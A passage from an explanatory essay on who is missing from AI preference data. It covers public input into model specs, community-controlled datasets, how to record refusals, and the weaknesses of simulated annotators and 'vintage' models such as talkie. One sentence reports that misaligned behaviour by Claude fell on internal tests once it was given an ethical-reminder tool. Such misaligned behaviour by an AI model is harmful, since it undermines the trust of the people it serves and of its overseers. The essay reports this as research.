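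An average of 80% could hide a small group that mostly disagreed, and OpenAI's method would tend to miss such a group because it looked for preferences shared across the crowd. The ranking model was also trained on earlier human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec.

OpenAI had a model look for patterns in the disagreements and test new wording, and separately had a researcher read the responses and draft changes. The researcher could infer from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had reasons that participants could not have weighed, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass political manipulation easier. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals,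 so it can't be sure that they would have recognised their own views in them. It published the data, so other researchers can look for groups whose views the average hides.

The 2026 meetings are the most likely of the three to bring up a view about mourning and prayer, because clergy took part. But clergy may describe what their tradition teaches more readily than what comforted the widow. The one experiment Anthropic reports came from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, who discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

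Coyne would not say that participants in any of these exercises had authority, because the companies could ignore what they said. Kevin Frazier argued similarly in Lawfare in August 2026 that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, do not come from a democratic process that shows the consent of the governed. Companies can also rewrite the documents afterwards. Anthropic replaced its list of principles in January 2026 with a constitution that *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* puts at 79 pages, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values that October. After such a rewrite, a participant would struggle to find out whether her contribution survived, unless the company had kept the kind of process record that Jo and Gebru recommend.

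### What collecting can do to testimony

Inviting people to contribute may also damage what they have to say. Carter supports filling gaps but raises several objections to how archivists do it. Drawing on Derrida, he argues that a new way of recording an activity changes the activity itself. A story a grandmother tells at a wake may have a different purpose and meaning when she tells it into a microphone for strangers. The archivist may also misunderstand her, and the transcript will leave out her pauses and the people she was looking at.

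The historian Pierre Nora asked whose will an oral history serves, the interviewer's or the speaker's. In preference data, this problem is most serious when someone converts testimony into a form a model can learn from. Suppose the widow says that after her husband died, a neighbour came every evening, cooked, and hardly spoke. A researcher who needs a principle might write "choose the response that offers more companionship". A model trained on it could produce long, affectionate messages, although the widow had valued someone who said very little.

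Anthropic had to do this kind of translation in 2023, when it turned statements such as "The AI should not do X" into "Choose the response that is more X". It acknowledged that the work was subjective. A developer can catch some errors by reading the principle back to the speaker, along with two replies the principle would favour. The widow can tell whether the replies resemble her neighbour, even if she could not write a better principle herself.

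Categories cause a related difficulty. The 1860 US census classified people as white, black or "mulatto", and by 1890 there were eight options, including "quadroon" and "octoroon". The officials who chose these labels limited what anyone could learn from the census about the people they classified. Jo and Gebru warn that researchers who know little about a minority often misclassify its members. Derrida warned that naming one excluded group can also hide others. For example, if a developer recruits 100 widows and announces that the dataset now includes bereaved people, nobody may look for parents who have lost a child. A widow may also resent being represented only as a widow when she has opinions on unrelated subjects, such as tax software.

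These objections are good reasons to involve people earlier, but weak reasons not to ask them at all. If nobody interviews the widow, the model will still answer other widows based on what younger and better-educated annotators thought would comfort them. That distorts her view more than a poor transcript would. The harder objection is that she may not want to take part. Carter reports the criticism that archivists can be arrogant to assume that every marginal group wants to be in a state archive.

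### Data that stay under a community's control

Some people would contribute if they could decide how their contributions were used. Mukurtu, a system for managing digital collections, lets Indigenous communities keep material under their own rules. Contributors can mark an item as sensitive, label it in their own vocabulary and state who may see, use or circulate it. Jo and Gebru suggest that crowdsourcing projects offer participants similar options. An annotator could then allow a company to use her judgments about recipes for any purpose, but her judgments about funerals only for testing.

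Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, applied the idea to data for AI. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. The station used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. It regards itself as the guardian of the data, not the owner. Under its licence, others get access only if they agree to respect Māori values, stay within what contributors consented to, and pass any benefits back to Māori. A preference dataset could use the same terms.

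A more general statement of such terms is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. They respond to the movement for open data, whose FAIR principles ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Open data can help a people whose records are scattered, but it can also let outsiders profit from those records without asking. CARE was not written for preference data, so the last column here is an inference:

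| Principle | What it asks | What it could mean for preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples gain from the data | The finished model works well in the community's language |
| Authority to control | They govern the collection and use of data about them | A community body must approve reuse by another company |
| Responsibility | Those who use the data account for how they support self-determination | The developer reports which models it trained and what changed |
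| Ethics | The people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | The developer drops questions about death that cause distress |

Giving a community control can conflict with what some of its members want. Its council might refuse a project that some of its young women want to join, perhaps because it expects them to criticise its views on marriage. The developer must then either override the council by recruiting the women or help silence them by leaving them out. One compromise might be to let the women speak for themselves but leave decisions about shared stories and ceremonies to the council. This fails when a woman cannot explain her own life without describing a ceremony. Widows raise the opposite problem because they have no council to negotiate for them.

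### Silence by choice

Carter takes from feminist writing on rhetoric a distinction between natural silences, which people choose, and unnatural silences, which power imposes on them, openly or covertly. The word "natural" is slightly misleading, because a natural silence can be a deliberate political act. Carter wants archivists to fight unnatural silences and respect natural ones, except when powerful people leave things out of the record to avoid blame. For example, if a company deleted its instructions to annotators to hide a mistake, others would have no duty to respect that silence, even though the company chose it.

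Refusal can serve a purpose that taking part would defeat. The poet M. NourbeSe Philip wrote that if listeners are not going to understand, keeping your silence "is more than a state of nonsubmission. It is resisting". Carter adds that a group that stays out of the archive has to preserve its stories by telling them. If the group dies out, its stories are lost, and he accepts that its members may want this.

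Refusal also comes in degrees. The librarian Violet Fox, quoted in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), uses "AI refusal" for a range of positions, from not using AI tools at all to not giving them priority. Similarly, someone could agree to help test a chatbot but not to help train it.

A developer often can't tell which kind of silence a refusal represents. One widow may refuse because she doesn't want a company to have her memories of her husband, another because the bus fare is more than the payment, and a third because she fears that immigration officials will see her answers. All three refusals look the same in a spreadsheet. Carter recommends investigation and discussion, guided by respect for the group's wishes. The developer could offer every widow travel costs, a local interviewer and a written limit on who sees the data, without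 asking any of them to justify herself. Those who still decline are more likely to be doing so because they don't want to take part.

Refusing to contribute can leave a community worse off than contributing when the company will release the model anyway. Suppose a community values having no chatbot at 0. A chatbot trained without its members gives them bad advice, which they value at −2. If they contribute, the advice improves to +1, but they lose 2 because they no longer control their knowledge, for a total of −1. They would therefore choose to contribute even though they would prefer no chatbot, so a developer would be wrong to take their participation as approval.

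If an agreement like Te Hiku's gave the community enough control to reduce its loss from 2 to 0.5, contributing would be worth +0.5, and the community would have a reason to take part. But the agreement is only as strong as the community's ability to withhold its data. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, could transcribe Māori without the station's recordings, because OpenAI had trained it on audio from the web. Preferences about mourning are harder to collect without people's help, although a company can guess at them from books and websites.

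### How a dataset could record a refusal

Most preference datasets have no way to record a refusal. A developer could start by recording separately the people it never invited, those who did not reply, those who declined everything, those who skipped certain questions, and those who withdrew later. Readers could then distinguish a refusal from a failure of recruitment, and would know that sending more invitations is the wrong response to a refusal.

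A developer can also report how much the refusals leave unknown. Suppose a developer invites 200 members of a community to compare two replies, and 120 answer, 50 decline and 30 never respond. Of the 120 who answer, 84, or 70%, prefer reply A. If the other 80 had all answered, the share preferring A could have been anywhere from 42%, if they all chose B, to 82%, if they all chose A. The developer can publish that range without inventing anybody's answer. Weighting the 120 answers to represent all 200 people would in effect record that 70% of those who declined or never responded also prefer A.

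Even the range is calculated as if everyone had a preference, when some of the 50 may have been rejecting the question. They might think no company should offer condolences by machine. The developer could let them record that objection as a separate answer and report it beside the 70%. Recording an objection would be voluntary, because requiring people to give reasons would turn their refusal into more data.

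Some people will not want the dataset to mention them at all. In a small community, the words "three of the four families declined" may identify them. Carter holds that a silence can be an act of resistance even if no one notices it. The developer could say only that its coverage of the region is incomplete and that it does not intend to fill the gap. Readers would learn less, and some might wrongly blame poor recruitment, but the families would go unmentioned, as they asked.

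Contributors should know before they begin when their data will go into training and what the developer can still undo if they withdraw after that. A developer can easily delete someone's judgments from a dataset, but a reward model already trained on them will keep their influence until the developer retrains it, and other companies may hold copies of the data.

A refusal should also affect what the finished model does. If a community has declined to explain its mourning customs, the developer can instruct the model not to present guesses about them as fact. When a member of the community writes about a death, the model can ask whether she would like it to keep any customs in mind, and she can decide how much to tell it.

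## Filling gaps with imagined or simulated people

A historian who can't interview the dead, or a developer who decides that finding the widow would take too long, might be tempted to imagine what the missing person would have said. Saidiya Hartman's essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) describes a way for historians to do this openly and explains why she stopped short of telling the story she wanted to tell.

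### Two girls aboard the Recovery

In June 1792 a British court tried John Kimber, captain of the slave ship *Recovery*, for murdering two African girls. The ship's surgeon, Thomas Dowling, testified that Kimber had flogged one of them severely for several days and that she died of it. Kimber's lawyer asked whether there had been another girl "of the name of Venus" in the same state. Dowling said there had been a girl of that name, but that she was not in the same state as far as he knew. Someone else mentioned that Venus, as the crew had named her, also had "the pox". Nobody said anything more about her at the trial. The jury acquitted Kimber of the first murder, and then of the second because there was no separate evidence for it.

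Hartman had written two sentences about Venus in an earlier book. She wanted to write about a friendship between the girls, with Venus holding her dying shipmate and whispering comfort to her. In the essay, she sketches this scene in a few lines, with a sailor who sees the girls together, and then withdraws it. Hartman "feared what I might invent", and came to think that she had mainly wanted to console herself. There was no allowance for grief on slave ships, so a tender scene of mourning would have softened what happened there. But her restraint also troubled her, and she asked whether leaving the girls as she found them had consigned them to oblivion.

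Hartman calls her method critical fabulation. The writer starts from archival research, rearranges the events, tells them from conflicting points of view, and uses the subjunctive to describe what might have happened. The method requires "narrative restraint, the refusal to fill in the gaps and provide closure". Hartman doesn't claim to recover the girls' lives or to give them a voice. She admits that her account depends on the same legal records and ledgers as any other and that it repeats their omissions. The story would not be a fake in Trouillot's sense, because she never claims that the friendship existed.

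Even if nobody can check such a story, it draws attention to questions the court had no reason to ask. The lawyers wanted to know about floggings and disease, so a friendship was unlikely to enter the record even if half the crew had seen it. A developer could use imagination in the same limited way, to think of questions that annotators were never asked.

### Asking models to complete a life

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could help with this work. Models often invent plausible details, and the researchers wanted to make use of that tendency. They gave each model a timeline of a real person's life with one event hidden and asked it to write the missing event. The prompt included the dates between which the event took place and, in some runs, the type of event.

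The timelines came from a collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought from the early 1700s onwards. A model trained on a document could reproduce the answer from memory, so the researchers searched the public training data of the OLMo 2 model family for every sentence in the collection. They removed the 21% of documents with at least 100 matches, along with folktales and stories. They then selected 156 people whose names were rare in both the collection and the training data, and used OpenAI's o3 model to write the timelines from the documents. Three specialists in African American studies checked 30 of the timelines and found 98.3% of the event summaries correct, though only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

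Software counted an answer as correct if its meaning was close enough to the real event, with a cut-off based on one history student's judgments. GPT-5-chat scored highest, at 59.7%, and most models stayed below 50%. Nobody outside OpenAI can search that model's training data, but one of the OLMo 2 models reached 58.8%, so memory probably doesn't explain the top scores. Scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and the same OLMo model scored only 24.5% with a different one.

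Models did best on a person's roles, such as a job or an office (44.8%), and worst on what the person thought or felt (24.9%). Preference data consist of what people think, so the second figure is more relevant here. A historian who used the models' guesses to fill in four missing opinions would get about three wrong and could not tell which.

The test is probably also easier than the real problem, because Sui and colleagues could score an answer only if somebody had recorded the event, and recorded events may differ from unrecorded ones. The trial of Captain Kimber would make a good timeline, but that timeline would not include a friendship between the girls. The researchers present the models' answers as candidates for scholars to investigate and want models to offer several possibilities instead of one, which is close to Hartman's practice. Their scoring is less like her practice because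 it rewards a model for filling the gap and gives no credit for leaving it open.

### A Wikipedia without "he" and "she"

An older experiment used invention to change a model, not to guess what happened. In *Back to the Future*, Talat and Lauscher (2022) borrowed the idea of potential histories from the theorist Ariella Azoulay. These are accounts of the past that bring out values and people the dominant account neglected. Their example was "xe", a pronoun some non-binary people use. They replaced every "he" and "she" in a large set of Wikipedia text with "xe" (and "him" or "his" with "xem" or "xyr"), then trained the language model RoBERTa further on the result.

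RoBERTa represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that it treats as related have similar lists. Talat and Lauscher measured

d = average similarity of "he", "she" and their forms to "person" − average similarity of "xe" and its forms to "person"

In the original model, d was positive in almost every combination of layers, meaning that "he" and "she" were closer to "person". After full retraining, d was negative in almost every combination. Training only a small add-on instead had a milder effect, but users could switch the add-on off to get the original model back.

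The experiment changed how a model represents a word. It didn't test whether the model treated people who use "xe" any better, and it provides no information about what they want. Talat and Lauscher also warn that someone could use the same method to erase a group from the history a model learns. Their altered Wikipedia is at least easy to recognise as fiction, because it refers to Napoleon as "xe".

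### Simulated annotators

Simulated annotators are harder to recognise as fiction. A developer tells a model to answer as a member of a group that is missing from the data, such as "a 70-year-old widow who left school at 12", and stores its choices as if a human annotator had made them. Survey researchers call the same practice silicon sampling. It costs very little, and the output has the same format as real data.

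The best evidence for filling gaps this way comes from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. For all three groups, a single model estimate was closer to the group's average than one person's guess at that average. For women, the model's estimate was about as accurate as averaging the direct answers of three to five women.

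That is less accurate than it sounds. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, the average of k randomly chosen women's yes-or-no answers has a typical error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / k)

This comes to 26 percentage points for three women and 20 for five. A developer who can afford only one or two annotators per item would still do better with the model, and many datasets have only one judgment per item. But with 50 women the error falls to about 6 points, whereas Amin and colleagues found that asking the same model repeatedly helped only modestly, because it kept giving nearly the same answer. They also say that people remain indispensable wherever taking part matters in itself, and for rare, under-represented or very specific groups, which include the widow's.

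Models do worse when they have to answer as individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. They compared these predictions with a lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same details. The models at best tied with the table on US social attitudes, and were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on values in 63 countries. They reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, which may be why simulated surveys often look convincing.

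The four models also exaggerated the importance of identity. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, but the results give little reason to expect larger models to do better, since the larger ones tested stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

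Simulated people's answers also vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated answers to 27 questions from the World Values Survey had only about 24% of the variance of real people's answers. On eight of the questions, mostly about serious moral wrongs, every simulated respondent gave the same answer. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) offers measures that can flag this loss of variation for individual respondents, but only on the questions a researcher has tested.

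When simulated people vary too little within each group, the groups look more distinct than they are, even if the model gets their averages right. If 1.5% of real variation is between groups and 98.5% is within them, cutting the variation within groups to 24% of its real size raises the share between groups to about 6%. If the model also exaggerates the gaps between groups fourfold, the upper end of what Chen, Zhu and Zheng found in a related test, that share rises to about 50%. A developer who simulated 1,000 widows might therefore find that nearly all of them want a prayer, and miss the many real widows who don't.

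### What happens when a model answers as a group

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) studied a task closer to preference annotation. They had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, first with no profile and then with instructions to answer as, for example, a Black annotator. They compared the models' ratings with those of real annotators from each group.

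Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a profile helped most base models, which have learned only to predict text. In models further trained to follow instructions, it brought the ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, but further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest loss for a single characteristic was for Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness, equivalent to moving about 30% of the model's ratings one step in the wrong direction on the five-point scale.

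The reason seems to be that the models acted on an expectation about each group. These are some of the shifts in models trained to follow instructions, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rating and group | Group's real difference from the average annotator | Change when the model answered as the group |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
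| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the models overstated the difference by about half. The models also predicted a difference for women, whose ratings hardly differed from the average. For Asian annotators' ratings of politeness, the models' predictions shifted in the wrong direction.

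Each text had only about six ratings, so the distribution of real people's ratings for one group on one text is very rough. The averages cover thousands of texts, though, and a second measure of accuracy supported the main results. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles are no substitute for recruiting people from the group.

An earlier study had found less of a problem with annotation. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people and compared answers from four 2023 models with answers from members of a group and from outsiders imitating that group. On open questions about life and politics, the models often sounded more like the outsiders. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, it focused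 on not being able to see the border. This effect disappeared when the models judged whether a message was toxic. The newer results for offensiveness suggest that a rating task doesn't always avoid the problem.

### The simulator learned from the same record

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explain why models tend to sound like outsiders. Online text rarely identifies its author's background, and the writer of a text that mentions "a blind person" may well be sighted. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely words, which favours the typical member of a group over the unusual one. Finally, the 37% of the world's population who had never used the internet had written none of the text on it.

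This makes the method circular. The developer wants to simulate the widow because she is missing from the preference data, but the reasons she is missing, such as not reading English and not being online, also kept her out of the text the simulator was trained on. Its portrayal of her is based on what journalists, novelists, charities and perhaps her grandchildren wrote. Its later training may make the portrayal less accurate, since that training commonly includes preference data that also leaves her out. If a developer then trains a new model on the simulated widow's choices, that model learns other people's idea of her, labelled as her own preferences.

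Simulation can still help in some cases. The error from undercoverage was m × (C − M), the missing share times the difference between the averages of the people covered and the people missing. If the developer fills the gap with simulated answers, their average, S, takes the place of C:

error = m × (S − M)

Simulation therefore improves the estimate only if S is closer to M than C is. In the earlier example, 80% of the covered users approved of a response, but only 20% of the missing users, who made up 30% of the total, would have. A simulator that predicted 50% approval among the missing users would halve the error, from 18 points to 9. But if 75% of them would have approved, and the simulator exaggerated how much they differed from the covered users and predicted 40%, including the simulated responses would increase the error from 1.5 points to 10.5.

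A developer can't tell these cases apart without knowing M, which nobody collected. Survey weighting visibly fails when a group has no annotators, but a simulator still produces an answer.

Ordinary checks may not catch the problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace an annotator, includes a simulation with ten annotators in two groups that disagree. When one group dominated the pool, a model that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed, while one that ignored that group did pass. The test measures whether the replacement maintains agreement in the pool, and a model that faithfully follows a minority lowers it.

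### Can a model speak for 1914?

Historians face an extreme version of the problem, since none of the people they study can correct a simulation. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether a modern model could write as someone from 1905 to 1914. They gave GPT-4o passages from books of the period and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second model, which estimates when a text was written, mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help.

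Further training on period passages worked much better. The dating model could hardly distinguish the output from real books, but human experts could. Shown four answers to a question, three from models and one from a real book, they picked the real one 56% of the time and the specially trained model's 30% of the time. A developer who checks simulated annotators only with an AI judge could similarly miss differences that human experts would notice.

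Underwood and colleagues also tried GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. It couldn't bring in later ideas, but it wrote less coherently. They tentatively conclude that simulating the past reliably may require training a model on period text from the start. They add that some anachronism may be unavoidable, because no one in 1914 ever talked with someone from our century.

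### The dispute over talkie

In April 2026 the AI researchers Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a much larger model of this kind, described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They built it to test how well a model can predict events after its training data end, and whether it can learn to program from a few examples when it has never read about computers. They also want to know which features of today's models come from human language in general and which come from the web. They chose 1930 as the cutoff because later works were still in copyright in the United States, and English because they are native speakers and need to check the data closely.

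They acknowledge that the separation from the present is imperfect, since some later facts got into the data, including details of the Second World War. They used old etiquette and letter-writing manuals to teach the model to hold a conversation, but a modern Claude model judged its answers during training, and an early version afterward wrote in lists like a modern web article.

In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack object that talkie speaks for the past "in the voice of its narrowest slice". Its training data leave out handwritten sources and almost everything in other languages, and white, male, well-off writers probably dominate what remains. When they asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered no and argued for segregation. Many Black parents in 1930 would have said yes, but a user told that talkie is "an LM from 1930" gets a single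 answer. Farr also says that she met two of the makers five months before the release and asked how they would acknowledge gaps, and that they showed only vague interest.

The makers haven't published the training data, so the critics had to infer what was in it. An independent test supports them. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tried talkie before its release and is enthusiastic about such models, asked it 100 times what year it was. He reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that the median answer was about 1860. When he asked 70 times about its age, job and home, the replies overwhelmingly described men, often Londoners, with jobs such as physician and journalist.

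Both sides have a point, because they are judging different uses. A forecasting experiment doesn't need a model that represents everyone alive in 1930, and the makers say they want to add other languages to broaden the perspectives in the data. But in their announcement they also invite readers to imagine talking to someone from the past, and the missing people matter a lot for that use. The critics also wanted the usual training against offensive answers, which the makers rejected as putting "their thumb on the scale". Such training would make talkie more pleasant but no more representative, and it would hide prejudices that were in print. The critics' other suggestion, a warning that the answers are incomplete and reflect a narrow perspective, seems better for both casual users and researchers.

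### When simulation is defensible

Simulation is safest when real people will correct it. A developer could ask a model to list twenty things that a religious widow might dislike about a message of condolence, then show the list to actual widows. If fifteen of the suggestions are wrong, the developer has wasted a few minutes of each interview. If the widows confirm one about prayer that nobody on the team had thought of, the exercise has found an objection missing from the stored data. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson similarly find simulation easier to defend when it supplements people in pilot studies instead of replacing them, or when the real task would expose people to distressing material. If variety is the aim, they recommend describing simulated people by their habits and interests rather than by labels such as race, since these descriptions produced at least as wide a range of answers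 with less stereotyping.

Breen would like to go somewhat further by creating imagined peasants and shopkeepers from parish and court records and having them debate the French monarchy. He thinks chatting with a simulated Abraham Lincoln, however, is a dead end. The debate would be "structured speculation" about what might have happened. Like the friendship Hartman imagined between the girls, it would be useful only to readers who knew it was speculation.

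Simulated answers should meet stricter conditions when they are used as measurements. The group should be well represented in the training text, the developer should need only an average, and some real members should have judged the same items. Suppose a model estimates that widows would find 60% of 1,000 replies comforting. Real widows then judge a random 50 and find 45% comforting, where the model had predicted 58%. The developer can subtract the 13-point difference from the original estimate and report 47%. This correction works only if the widows who took part resemble those who didn't, and a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error, but the estimate now partly reflects real widows' judgments. Polling organisations may reasonably want a stricter rule. The Pew Research Center does not simulate public opinion with AI at all, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake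 respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026).

Whatever the use, a dataset should label simulated judgments as simulated, state which model and instructions produced them, and exclude them from any count of participants. Otherwise a later user who finds 500 judgments from "widows over 70" will think that real widows gave them.

Some gaps should stay open even if a simulation could fill them accurately. A perfect prediction of how a minority would vote doesn't give its members a vote, so simulated annotators can supply evidence in Coyne's sense but never authority. If a community has declined to tell a company how it mourns, using a model to answer in the community's name overrides that decision.
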